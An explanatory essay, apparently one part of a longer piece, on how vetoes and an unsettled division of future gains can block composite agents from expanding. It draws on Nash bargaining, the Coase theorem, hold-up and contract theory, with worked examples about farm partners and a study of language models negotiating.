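# How an unsettled division of future gains can block unanimous agreement to expand

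## Composite agents, vetoes and agreements about the future

A composite agent, such as a business partnership, is an agent whose decisions result from several members, each with its own goals. Some researchers also model a single human mind, or a single AI system, as a composite of parts with different goals. In many composite agents, each member has a veto, the power to stop a joint action by refusing consent. A veto protects its holder against the rest of the group, but it can also keep the group from growing, even when growth could benefit everyone.

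Suppose a farm has two partners, Ada and Ben. If each gives up 2 sacks of grain as seed for a new field, the field will yield 10 sacks at harvest, a net gain of 6. Planting it is an acquisition, a joint action that requires giving something up now and brings the agent more resources later. But the partners have not settled how to divide the harvest, and Ben, judging by earlier years, expects to get only 1 of the 10 sacks. He would be giving up 2 sacks to receive 1, so he refuses, and Ada misses out on a gain of 7 that she could have shared with him. Both partners would have gained from any split that gave each of them more than 2 sacks.

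Language models acting as negotiators run into a simpler version of the same trouble. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model play three representatives, each with instructions to get the most points for its own group. One representative asked for a plan, another chose the single plan that went to a vote, and any no vote left all three groups with a fixed payoff. In one game the possible outcomes were these:

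| Outcome | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan that the second representative asked for | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan that the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise open to the proposer | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| No agreement | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second representative voted no because 33 is less than 42, and the proposer's group finished with 41 when it could have had 57. Ali's final experiment had 60 games, each with two versions of the proposer. Voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and a group that would have lost points blocked each of the other 83, so the failures came from the offers rather than the voting. When the proposer could see how many groups each plan would benefit, agreements that were good for everyone rose from 6 in 60 games to 31 in 60.

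Abolishing the veto did not help in an earlier set of games that Ali ran with a different model. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each of them left some group with fewer points. Under unanimity, two passed, and both were good for everyone. These were small games in which the same model played every role, the payoffs were known and there was one final offer. Ben's position is harder in one respect, because he has to vote before anyone has made an offer about the harvest.

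### What makes several members one agent

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a simple formal model of an agent whose members, which he calls "subagents", can each veto a change. He starts from an agent with a gap in its preferences. It prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain, and likes the two toppings together best, but between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone it keeps whichever it already has. This is different from indifference, because an indifferent agent would swap back and forth for free. The behaviour can be explained by a committee of two in which one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and a change is made only if neither ends up worse off.

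A committee with a unanimity rule can exactly reproduce any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as those preferences never run in a circle. To build the committee, one places the options in a space with one dimension per member, so that the agent prefers B to A exactly when B is higher along every dimension. The smallest possible committee has one member for each dimension the space needs, and the pizza case needs two.

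Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Traders accept only trades that leave none of them worse off, and how wealth is spread among them affects what the market as a whole will hold later. Yet they will never spontaneously redistribute that wealth, since somebody would lose by it. Once partners have divided a harvest, whoever came out ahead can likewise block any revision. The only good time for a member who expects to lose out in that division to object is therefore before the acquisition.

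That last step goes beyond the model's proof, because Ben is guessing at a future share, while Wentworth dealt with choices whose outcomes are certain and left uncertainty as an open problem. Also, not every part of a real agent needs a formal veto. A reader commenting on the essay suggested considering only the parts strong enough to block a given decision, because among those the agent behaves like a unanimous committee. Wentworth later revised this account in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), arguing that members with vetoes can gain by contracting with each other in advance.

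Partnership law provides a close human counterpart. Under section 24 of the United Kingdom's *Partnership Act 1890*, a majority of partners can decide ordinary matters, but changing the nature of the business or admitting a new partner requires the consent of all existing partners. If Ada wanted to turn the farm into a mill, Ben could stop her. Unless they agree otherwise, partners also share capital and profits equally and draw no pay for working in the business. A partner deciding whether to consent therefore knows the default division, but it may be a bad one for a partner who would do most of the milling, and that partner would want a special agreement first.

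A group that blocks itself in this way may not count as one agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a behavioural test, by which a group is a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what it does. They illustrate it with a learning system made of an "actor", which picks the action with the highest predicted reward, and a "critic", which tries only to make the predictions accurate. Neither part aims at the actual reward, but the pair behaves as if it did. They also measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into a collective agent, so the answer can be a matter of degree. By this test, a farm that keeps turning down fields both partners could use seems to be less of an agent than one that plants them. An observer who predicted the first farm's behaviour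 from a single goal of having more grain would keep getting it wrong.

### Fallbacks and the Nash bargaining solution

Whether a member refuses depends on what it gets if there is no agreement. This is the member's fallback, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. For Ada and Ben it is the farm as it stands, with 2 sacks of seed still in each partner's store. Fallbacks rule out some divisions and usually leave a great many standing. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave what became the standard way to pick one:

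$$\max_{(u_1,u_2)\in S}\ (u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2), \qquad u_1\ge d_1,\ u_2\ge d_2$$

Here $S$ is the set of outcomes the two can reach together, $u_i$ is the value of an outcome to member $i$, and $d_i$ is that member's fallback. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains over the fallbacks. With more than two members, the product has one factor for each member.

Nash derived the product by asking what a reasonable solution must look like, and he set three conditions. First, the bargainers do not settle on an outcome if another would be better for both. Second, if their positions are symmetric, they gain equally. Third, if options they would not have chosen disappear, their choice stays the same. The units in which each bargainer measures value are arbitrary, so rescaling either one's values must not change the outcome.

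The proof that only the product rule fits starts by setting both fallbacks to zero and stretching the two scales until the point with the largest product is at (1, 1). No reachable outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because the bargainers could mix such an outcome with (1, 1) to get a larger product. The whole set of reachable outcomes therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the two bargainers, and for that square the first two conditions make (1, 1) the solution. Shrinking the square back to the real set removes only outcomes that were not chosen, so (1, 1) remains the solution.

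In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. Jack gains so little that one more point for him raises the product more than two more points for Bill.

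If the two could also pay each other, and their valuations were sums of money, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack 5, and each would gain 9. Whenever both sides can pay in a common currency, the bargain gives them equal profits. Ada and Ben can use grain as their currency, so by this rule they would split the 10 sacks evenly and gain 3 each. It is much less clear whether the parts of a mind have anything that works as money.

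Geometric rationality, a theory of choice developed by Scott Garrabrant, uses the same product inside a single agent. The agent picks the policy that maximises the product of its members' expected gains, each raised to the power of that member's weight. If any member gains nothing, the product is zero, so the agent cannot sacrifice one member's entire gain to benefit the others, as it could if it added the gains instead.

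Nash assumes that bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and that each knows exactly what the other wants. The formula then gives the share each should expect, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will hand over that share at harvest time.

### What costless bargaining would achieve

On the face of it, Ada should be able to get Ben to drop his veto by offering him 4 or 5 sacks, which would still leave her better off than with no field. The economist Ronald Coase made the general version of this argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), and illustrated it with an English court case. A doctor had won the right to stop a neighbouring confectioner from running machinery, because the noise kept him from listening to his patients' chests. Coase pointed out that the ruling need not decide whether the machinery runs. If running it is worth more to the confectioner than quiet is to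 the doctor, the confectioner can pay the doctor to put up with it. If the court had ruled the other way, the doctor could have paid for quiet, and would have done so only if quiet was worth more. With costless bargaining, the machinery runs in the same cases under either ruling, and the ruling settles only who pays whom.

Economists call this the Coase theorem and have argued about it for decades. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, finds dozens of different statements of it, many of them inconsistent with one another, and quotes one critic's verdict that it is "tautological, incoherent, or wrong", depending on the version. In the version Medema defends, rational parties with no transaction costs will use resources efficiently no matter who holds the rights at the start. Further assumptions about their preferences and wealth are needed to conclude that they will use resources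 the same way whoever starts with the rights.

Only the first part matters for Ada and Ben. Applied to members instead of neighbours, it becomes the benchmark for a composite agent. If bargaining is costless and promises are enforceable, the members should find a division that each prefers to its fallback, and the acquisition should go ahead. A veto that blocks a worthwhile acquisition is a sign that one of those conditions has failed.

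The benchmark assumes that some available outcome is better for everyone, which is not guaranteed even in formal models of composite agents. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026; first released in 2025) treats each member of a composite as a probability distribution over outcomes. A member's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. The composite's distribution is a weighted geometric average of the members' distributions, and a member benefits if its expected welfare is higher under the composite's distribution than under its own.

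With two members who disagree and only two possible outcomes, no choice of weights can help one without hurting the other. The composite's probability always falls between the members' own, and a member gains only if the composite gives its favoured outcome a higher probability than the member does. If both favour the same outcome, the one that favours it more strongly loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose. Lee and colleagues show that with three or more outcomes, every member can gain in some groups, while in others no weights allow this. If the composite takes an ordinary weighted average instead, no group can have all its members gain, however many outcomes there are. Coase's argument depends on compensation, which members in this model cannot give each other, so the result limits where the benchmark applies without contradicting it.

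Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". Real parties have to find each other, state their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and then check that everyone keeps to it. Members of one agent may find the early steps easy, since they already deal with each other every day. Keeping everyone to the terms is harder because of the timing. The doctor can go back to insisting on quiet if the confectioner stops paying, but Ben cannot recover seed he has already planted.

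Ben needs an advance agreement, one made before the acquisition that sets out how the partners will divide its gains. A promise of 5 sacks would be enough if the field could only ever produce grain. But the field may turn out to have clay worth selling, or a neighbour may offer to rent it, and the partners are unlikely to foresee everything. An agreement that does not cover every situation that may arise is an incomplete contract, and most agreements about the future are incomplete to some degree.

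Rajan and Zingales (1995), in *The Tyranny of Inequality*, trace failures to cooperate back to this incompleteness. They consider closely related parties who fail to sign peace treaties or make investments, and whose close contact makes hidden information a poor explanation. They argue that when two parties deal with each other repeatedly and can contract on only part of the relationship, each one's property rights come to depend on what happens between them. How much they produce can then no longer be separated from who gets it, and they may pass up even an opportunity they could fully contract on. The problem is especially severe when one of the two has relatively poor productive opportunities. The argument is about separate parties, but it applies fairly easily to the farm. Ben might refuse the new field even with his 5 sacks guaranteed in writing, if he expected the larger farm to leave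 him with less say over everything the agreement did not cover.

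## Working out which members would veto an acquisition

Ben turned down the new field because he expected to put in 2 sacks and get 1 back. Any member of a composite agent can make the same comparison. It consents if the share of the gains it expects is at least as large as its contribution plus whatever it expects to lose from what it already holds:

$$E[s_i]\ \ge\ c_i+\ell_i$$

$s_i$ is member $i$'s share of what the acquisition yields, $c_i$ is its contribution, and $\ell_i$ is the expected loss on its existing holdings. $E[s_i]$ is the average of the shares the member might get, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. Under a unanimity rule, the acquisition goes ahead only if the inequality holds for every member. The committee in *Why Subagents?* follows this rule for the case where the shares are certain.

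With 5 sacks guaranteed and a contribution of 2, Ben would gain 3 sacks. He would still vote no if he thought the larger farm would reduce his influence over everything else and he valued that loss at more than 3 sacks.

The test does not depend on how Ben's share compares with Ada's. Suppose Ada supplies all the seed for the field, Ben's existing holdings are safe, and Ada will keep 9.9 of the 10 sacks. Ben gains a tenth of a sack and gives up nothing, so he should consent. If he threatens to refuse in the hope of a better offer, he is comparing Ada's offer with the one he expects next rather than with the farm as it stands. If a member can refuse today and vote again later, the value of waiting belongs on the right-hand side of the test.

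A tiny share may not be enough for a member that cares about what the others get. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (2026) contains a theorem that when people feel friendship or enmity towards each other, a unanimity rule can block even reforms that would benefit everyone. For example, if enmity makes each sack Ada gains bother Ben as much as losing a fiftieth of a sack himself, her 9.9 sacks bother him as much as losing about a fifth of a sack. That outweighs the tenth of a sack he gains, so he votes no.

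### An example with three members

Suppose members A, B and C hold 40, 30 and 30 units of some resource. An acquisition would cost each of them 10 and yield 90 in total, for a net gain of 60.

If they bargain first, the fallback is no acquisition, and each keeps what it has. They can all pay in the same resource, so the Nash bargaining solution gives them equal gains. Each member takes 30 of the 90, for a net gain of 20. A's larger holding makes no difference, because the formula depends only on gains over the fallback.

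If the members bargain after the acquisition, each has already spent 10, and the fallbacks are different. Say A could keep 63 of the 90 without a deal, perhaps because it controls the equipment, while B and C would get nothing. Only the remaining 27 depends on cooperation, and the Nash solution gives each member 9 of it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain if they bargain first | +20 | +20 | +20 |
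| Share of the 90 if they bargain afterwards | 72 | 9 | 9 |
| Net gain if they bargain afterwards | +62 | −1 | −1 |

B and C expect this, so they veto the acquisition, and A loses the 20 it would have had from bargaining first. A's strong position is worth nothing to it if the others can block the acquisition that would put it there. If A could keep only 60 without a deal, B and C would each get 10, just enough to cover their contributions, and A would gain 60 overall. A would benefit greatly from giving up 3 units of bargaining strength, if it could do so in a way the others could rely on.

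The forecast also depends on how the later talks would work. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied bargainers who take turns making offers and want to settle either because they are impatient or because the talks might break down. As those pressures become negligible, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, provided the right fallback is used. If A collects its 63 while the talks are stalled, 63 is its fallback and it ends up with 72.

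But A may be able to get the 63 only by ending the talks for good. Economists often analyze that situation with the outside option principle, under which the chance to walk away affects the deal only if it is worth more than its holder would get by staying. A would get 30 by staying, so the 63 does affect the deal, but B and C need only match it. They would then share the remaining 27, so each would get 13.5, come out 3.5 ahead, and vote yes.

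That calculation applies a principle about two bargainers to three, and the principle isn't fully reliable even for two. *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options* (Cunyat, 1998) reviews a model in which either side can walk out after any rejected offer, including its own. Whoever is making an offer can then present it as final, many different divisions become possible, and even a worthless outside option can change the result. B's vote may therefore depend on details of the later talks that B cannot yet know.

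### Voting before anyone knows who will be strong

B and C vote no because they know that A will be the strong member. Suppose instead that the members know only that one of the three will be strong, with equal chances. Each then has a one-in-three chance of getting 72 and a two-in-three chance of getting 9. The average is 30, which is 20 more than the contribution, so all three consent, although two of them will end up losing 1. B would consent at any chance above 1 in 63 of being strong, since it stands to gain 62 or lose 1. If the members learn before voting that A is the strong one, B and C vote no again because they are confident of a poor share. Not knowing who will be strong therefore makes agreement easier in this example.

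*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) makes a well-known political economy argument in the opposite direction, to explain why governments so often reject policies that would raise total income. In its first example, 60 percent of people work in a sector that a reform would hurt, and 40 percent work in one that it would help. A third of those in the hurt sector would switch to the other sector and gain too. That means 60 percent of the population would gain 0.2 each and 40 percent would lose 0.2 each, so a majority would favor the reform once it was in place. But nobody in the hurt sector knows beforehand who will be able to switch. Each of them expects to lose 0.067 on average, so they vote the reform down.

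Uncertainty can also get an unpopular reform adopted. In another of their examples, 90 percent of people start in the sector the reform hurts. Of the whole population, 30 percent would gain 0.3 each and 70 percent would lose 0.067 each. People who start in the hurt sector would gain 0.015 on average, so everyone votes yes, and afterwards the 70 percent who lost regret their vote.

Fernandez and Rodrik argue that under majority rule, voters can repeal a bad reform once they find out how they fare, but they go on rejecting a good one because they never see its effects. This fits trade reform in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments imposed it over the objections of businesses that later became its firmest defenders. Antonio Ciccone's comment on the article, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), weakens the claim that bad reforms are easier to undo. A reform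 draws people into the activities it rewards, and they then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known everything at the start.

Composite agents with vetoes use a different voting rule, and it changes the results:

| | Majority rule, before people know | Majority rule, after they know | Unanimity, before they know | Unanimity, after they know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reform that benefits 60 percent | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
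| Reform that benefits 30 percent | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Under unanimity, if members judge the odds correctly and care only about averages, uncertainty can no longer block a reform that would pass if everyone knew their position. Such a reform would leave nobody worse off, so nobody can expect an average loss beforehand. Unanimity also changes how repeal works. If undoing the reform takes everyone's consent, the 30 percent who gained can keep it in place against the other 70, but if the reform lapses unless everyone renews it, any one loser can end it.

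### The cost of waiting to find out

Members who can delay the vote may learn whether they would gain or lose before they cast it. Ginzburg (2024), in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, imagines a railway through two regions. Both must approve it and both must pay, but only the region where a large firm then builds a factory will benefit. If the railway costs each region 0.3 and the benefit is worth 1, each region needs at least a 30 percent chance of getting the factory before it will vote yes. Once the firm announces its choice, the other region blocks the railway permanently.

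Suppose an announcement in favour of region A would probably come sooner than one in favour of region B. Every day without news then makes A less hopeful and B more hopeful. A wants to vote straight away, while B prefers to wait, but B knows that A will withdraw its support if its odds fall too low. When the project costs more, A would withdraw sooner, so B has to agree sooner. This leaves less time for an announcement that would block the project, so a worse project can be more likely to win approval. With the figures Ginzburg uses to graph this effect, raising each region's cost from 0.25 to 0.40 increases the chance of approval from about 46 percent to about 62 percent. In this model, a compulsory waiting period never improves total welfare, but a deadline often does.

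Members may prefer not to know who will be strong before they vote. In the example with A, B and C, each expects to gain 20 if they vote without knowing, but nothing if they find out first, so each would pay up to 20 not to find out. In *When collective ignorance is bliss*, Ginzburg and Guerra (2019) let laboratory committees vote on whether to learn, for free, how a reform would affect them. The committees were much more likely to vote against learning where the theory predicted they would.

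How much someone wants their group to have information depends on what the group would do with it. *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions* (Figueroa, Guerra and Silva, 2026) gives the example of Jane, who faces a policy that is equally likely to bring her 6 or −1, while rejecting it brings 0. If she decided alone, learning the outcome first would be worth 0.5 to her, because half the time she would avoid losing 1. The information would be worth nothing to her in a group that would outvote her whenever she wanted to reject the policy, but 3 in a group that would reject the policy without information and adopt it whenever it suited her.

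They proved that this pattern holds under any voting rule, including unanimity, and then tested it on students at a Colombian university, each grouped with two computer players. The students behaved as predicted when the information could change which policy they themselves preferred, but the results were inconclusive when it couldn't.

Oil fields also provide evidence, and the sums there were much larger. Several companies often hold drilling leases over the same underground reservoir, and under American law each owns whatever it pumps out. They therefore race to drill, which lowers the pressure and leaves much of the oil trapped. The remedy, which the industry calls unitization, is for one operator to run the whole field and the companies to share the revenue. Companies on the Slaughter field in west Texas failed to agree on this and ended up with 28 separate areas. They then drilled 427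 wells along the boundaries, for about $156 million in total, just to stop oil from crossing them.

In *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, Libecap and Wiggins (1985) traced success or failure largely to when the companies negotiated. Before drilling, one lease looks much like another, and companies readily agree to share by acreage. After drilling, each has its own idea of what its lease is worth. On the Prentice field in Texas, engineers' estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped to hold up an agreement for nine years. The rules in three states produced very different results:

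| State | When companies could agree | Consent needed | Share of 1975 output from fully unitized fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | Before drilling | Majority | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After development | 63 percent, by acreage | 38% |
| Texas | After development | Everyone | 20% |

The gap between Wyoming and Texas can't all be due to timing, because Wyoming also let a majority decide and exempted unitized leases from a federal limit on acreage. Comparing fields within Wyoming gives better evidence of the effect of timing. On older federal fields that companies had developed before trying to unitize, talks were slow and often failed, as they did in Texas, even though the same exemption applied.

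### Risk aversion and differing forecasts

So far the members have cared only about averages. A risk-averse member also dislikes the spread of possible results, so the test has to use the value it places on each final holding:

$$E[u_i(h_i-c_i-\ell_i+s_i)]\ \ge\ u_i(h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is what the member holds now, and $u_i$ is a measure of value that rises more slowly as holdings grow. A common choice is the logarithm, for which halving a holding lowers its value by as much as doubling it raises it. With this measure, three equally likely results are together worth the cube root of their product. If B doesn't know who will be strong, it has an equal chance of each of three results, which are 92, 29 and 29 units. That is worth as much to B as a certain 42.6, well above the 30 it has now, so it still consents.

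If each contribution rises to 25 and whichever member turns out strong takes all 90, B still gains 5 on average. But it has a one-in-three chance of ending up with 95 and otherwise ends up with 5. B values that gamble the same as a certain 13.3, which is less than the 30 it starts with, so it vetoes the acquisition. If the members instead agree beforehand to take 30 each, B is sure to finish with 35 and votes yes. The agreement removes the veto by removing the risk, and leaves every member's average unchanged.

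Risk aversion also weakens the result that uncertainty can't block good reforms under unanimity. A member that is certain to gain from the final outcome still has no reason to object, but reforms that rely on a slim average gain are easier to block. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example of a reform that passes unanimously, someone in the hurt sector has an expected gain of 0.015 but a seven-in-nine chance of losing. A fairly small dislike of risk could make that person vote no. They add that making a reform larger, which can otherwise win people over, may put off risk-averse voters because it raises the stakes.

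Each member also votes on its own forecast, and these forecasts may conflict. If A, B and C are each sure that one of the others will be strong, each expects a share of 9 and all three veto, although one of them must be wrong. *Why Not Subagents?* mentions that differing beliefs can leave no contract that both sides like, but can also make room for bets and insurance. Here the members could easily arrange insurance by agreeing that whoever turns out strong will compensate the other two. Each would gladly sign because each expects to receive the compensation.

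Overconfidence has the opposite effect, producing consent that means very little. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes voters choosing a rule for deciding on an amendment. Supporters and opponents of the amendment each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side, so they all back a two-thirds rule. Economists call this spurious unanimity because the two groups' beliefs can't both be true.

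A composite agent could approve a wasteful acquisition in the same way. Suppose A, B and C would each have to contribute 10 to acquire something that yields 24, all of which will go to the strongest member. If each thinks it has a 50% chance of being the strongest, each expects to get 12, so all three vote yes and together contribute 30 to get 24. If they had to agree on the shares before voting, they would discover the mistake, because no division of 24 can give all three of them their 10 back.

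## Checking whether contributions can be exploited after they are made

When A, B and C bargained after the acquisition, B and C had to settle for 9 units each because they could not take back the 10 they had contributed. Economists call it hold-up when one party exploits another's past investment by bargaining after the other can no longer recover its cost. This can happen even to a member that starts out in a strong position, because contributing weakens that position.

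### How a contribution weakens its owner

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrated the problem with the example of a printing press. Its owner installs it for a newspaper publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even, because the press costs $4,000 a day to buy and $1,500 a day to run. The only other customer in the area would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the payment to just over $3,500. The owner will accept this, despite losing almost $2,000 a day, because every alternative is worse. Without the second customer, the publisher could cut the payment to about $2,500, since moving the press elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day after running costs.

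Before installing the press, the owner could have dealt with any publisher, and competition among them kept the price fair. Afterwards, the owner could in practice deal with only one. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". In an experiment titled *Does the Fundamental Transformation Deter Trade?*, the prospect of such a change deterred people mainly because they disliked risk, and a risk that depended purely on chance had the same effect. About a quarter of the participants showed additional reluctance.

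The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper can't wait a week for another press, so the owner could invent a breakdown and demand more than $5,500. Even a contract that a court would certainly enforce does little to protect a publisher whose paper has to come out tomorrow. Klein and colleagues point out that both sides waste resources protecting themselves, for example by keeping standby equipment, holding larger stocks or choosing less specialized machines. Their preferred remedy for highly specialized assets is common ownership. Newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who are in less of a hurry and can use a press anywhere in the country, generally did not.

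A simpler game isolates the decision to invest. A supplier can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine to one customer's site. The machine is worth $10,000 to the customer as it is and $22,000 if adapted, and it is worth nothing to anyone else. The customer sees whether the supplier has adapted the machine, then names a price, which the supplier can accept or refuse.

We can solve the game by starting from the end. Suppose the supplier has adapted the machine and the customer offers 1. The supplier loses 7 if it accepts and 8 if it refuses, so it accepts. It would also have accepted 1 for the unadapted machine. Adapting therefore costs 8 and brings in nothing extra, so a supplier that expects this offer does not adapt. The customer gets a machine worth 10 instead of 22, and together they miss a net gain of 4.

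The supplier could always veto the price, but doing so would only have made a bad position slightly worse. Its real protection was the chance to refuse before spending anything. In a composite agent, a veto over the final division likewise does little to protect a member that has already contributed.

How easily a member can be exploited depends on whether it can take back its contribution and what else it could do with it. Time and attention can't be taken back. Suppose one part of a person cares about music and another about a career, and the musical part gives up three years of evenings so that the person can qualify as a lawyer. The higher income comes later, and the musical part can't threaten to take the evenings back if none of the money is spent on music. The research here deals with separate parties, so hold-up applies to the parts of a mind only by analogy, but the argument requires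 only that members bargain after one of them has contributed.

### What a contract can and cannot protect

The supplier and customer could sign a contract before the supplier decides whether to adapt the machine. Both can see whether the supplier has done it, but a court can't check, so they can't simply make the price depend on whether the machine was adapted.

Suppose the supplier and customer fix the price at 15. The supplier gets 15 whether or not it adapts the machine, so it skips the work and saves the 8 it would cost. The customer would then pay 15 for a machine worth 10, so it refuses to sign. A guaranteed price protects the supplier from a low offer, but it also removes the supplier's reason to adapt the machine.

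A better contract gives the customer the option to buy the machine for 15 after seeing it, with no sale if the customer declines. The customer will buy an adapted machine, which is worth 22, but not an unadapted one, which is worth 10. The supplier therefore earns 7 by adapting and nothing otherwise, so it adapts, and the customer also gains 7. The court doesn't need to know whether the machine was adapted, because the customer will buy it only if it was.

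The option price has to be between 10 and 22. At a lower price the customer would buy the machine unadapted, and at a higher one it would never buy. Any price in this range also covers the supplier's cost of 8. A price of 15 is acceptable to both sides if the alternative is no dealings at all. But if the customer could count on getting the unadapted machine for almost nothing, it would already gain nearly 10 and would turn down an option that gave it only 7. Both would then prefer the option only at a price between about 10 and 12, unless the supplier also made a payment up front.

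Now suppose the customer can let the option lapse and offer a different price. After seeing the adapted machine, it declines to pay 15 and offers 1. The supplier accepts for the same reason as before. This is renegotiation, because the supplier consents to the new price and the customer has broken no promise. The supplier can foresee this, so it does not adapt the machine, and the contract achieves nothing.

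Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, showed that this failure is general. They distinguish "selfish" investments, which benefit the party that makes them, from "cooperative" ones, which directly benefit its partner. If an investment is cooperative and the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, a contract does no better than leaving everything to later bargaining.

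The customer's power to make a final offer isn't essential to the problem. Rosenkranz and Schmitz (2006), in *Can Coasean bargaining justify Pigouvian taxation?*, work through a version in which the parties reach the Nash bargaining solution and split the value of the trade equally. With the numbers above, the supplier would get 11 for an adapted machine and 5 for an unadapted one. The extra 6 still doesn't cover the cost of 8. More generally, if the supplier's bargaining power gets it a fraction $\alpha$ of whatever the machine is worth, it invests only if

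$$\alpha\,(v_h-v_l)\ \ge\ c$$

where $v_h$ and $v_l$ are the values with and without the investment and $c$ is its cost. Here the supplier would need at least two-thirds of the value. If it gets less, no contract can make it invest, as Eric Maskin and John Moore proved. Every contract that might do so has to threaten some wasteful result, such as leaving a useful machine unsold, and the parties will always bargain their way out of that result when it arrives.

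Coase's benchmark relied on the parties finding every deal that would benefit them both, but Rosenkranz and Schmitz point out that in this case their readiness to make such deals causes the trouble. Ada and Ben could agree to leave a drained field unplanted unless Ben gets 15 sacks. But if Ada offered him 1 sack at planting time, both would be better off dropping the agreement.

Contracts work much better with selfish investments. Suppose the machine is always worth 22 to the customer, and the supplier can spend 8 to cut its own production cost from 12 to nothing. Without a contract, the customer offers just enough to cover production and keeps the whole saving. With an enforceable price of 15, the supplier earns 3 if it doesn't invest and 7 if it does, so it invests. Renegotiation is no longer a danger, because the supplier can reject any worse offer, insist on delivering at 15, and keep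 the saving.

*Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1995) proved that an option held by the seller can produce efficient investment and trade even with renegotiation. The seller decides whether to deliver, and the payment depends on that decision, so a court has to be able to verify delivery. *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) showed a similar result for an ordinary contract with a fixed quantity, a fixed price and the usual legal remedies for breach.

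Edlin and Reichelstein's contract sets a quantity before anyone knows how much the customer will need. If the customer needs less, the supplier still gets paid as if its cheaper production were in full use, which encourages it to invest too much. If the customer needs more, the two have to bargain over the extra quantity, and the supplier loses part of the return on its investment. Edlin and Reichelstein call these effects a "breach subsidy" and a "holdup tax", and show that the right contract quantity makes them cancel out on average. When both parties invest, this result generally requires a court that will order them to do exactly what they agreed, because damages for lost profit would not give both the right incentives. Even then, it holds only under a further condition on their costs and values.

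Many contributions to a joint acquisition are partly selfish, benefiting the contributor, and partly cooperative, benefiting other members. If Ben buys a better spade, he can dig the same ditch in less time, and an agreement to pay him 5 sacks per ditch lets him keep the benefit. If he puts the same effort into improving soil that Ada will farm, the benefit goes to her, and he has to hope for a share. A member deciding whether to consent should therefore consider who will benefit from its contribution as well as what the agreement promises.

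### Exceptions for contributions that help others

One exception to the result on cooperative investments depends on who completes the trade. In *Contract, Renegotiation, and Hold Up* (Buzard and Watson 2009), one party takes the physical step that completes it, such as installing a part, and a court can see what that party did. A contract can then give that party a fixed payoff, whatever the quality of the investment, and leave the rest to its partner. If the partner is the investor, it receives the full benefit of investing and the hold-up problem disappears. A contract generally can't achieve this if the investor also completes the trade. By analogy, Ada and Ben might manage such an agreement if Ben drains a field and Ada plants it, but would find it harder if Ben did both.

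Some contracts set their terms based on what the parties report happened. Göller's *Contract, Renegotiation, and Holdup* describes an earlier result by Watson that these contracts can achieve the most when renegotiation is impossible, less when it happens before the reports, and the least when it happens after them.

Another remedy is to refund the investor's costs. Che and Chung (1999), in *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments*, compare ways of setting damages for breach of contract. Damages based on the investor's lost profit lead to no cooperative investment. A penalty that the parties set in advance does better but still falls short. Repaying what the investor spent in reliance on the contract works best, and with renegotiation it leads to efficient investment. But someone must be able to tell how much the investor spent, which the impossibility result assumes a court doesn't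 know. Members of the same agent may know better than a court what each of them gave up, so a rule for refunding contributions could be worth considering.

Rosenkranz and Schmitz suggest a remedy that doesn't require anyone to check the investment. The government taxes the customer at 50 percent but lets it deduct whatever it pays the supplier, so each extra dollar for the supplier costs the customer only 50 cents. With equal bargaining power, the price rises from 11 to 22 for an adapted machine and from 5 to 10 for an unadapted one. With the tax, investing brings the supplier an extra 12, more than the 8 it costs.

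If the same two parties must cover any shortfall, however, they will allow for that when they bargain, and the effect disappears. Ada and Ben couldn't set up such a scheme by themselves, but a composite agent with a third member might be able to, if that member were willing to bear the risk.

Whether the others can see a contribution also matters. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, note that secrecy has opposite effects on the two kinds of investment. A supplier that secretly cuts its own costs may keep more of the savings, because the customer doesn't know how low an offer the supplier would accept. But the supplier has no reason to improve the customer's machine secretly, because the customer can't offer more for an improvement it doesn't know about. A member whose contribution mainly helps the others should therefore want them to see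 it.

### People and language models in the same game

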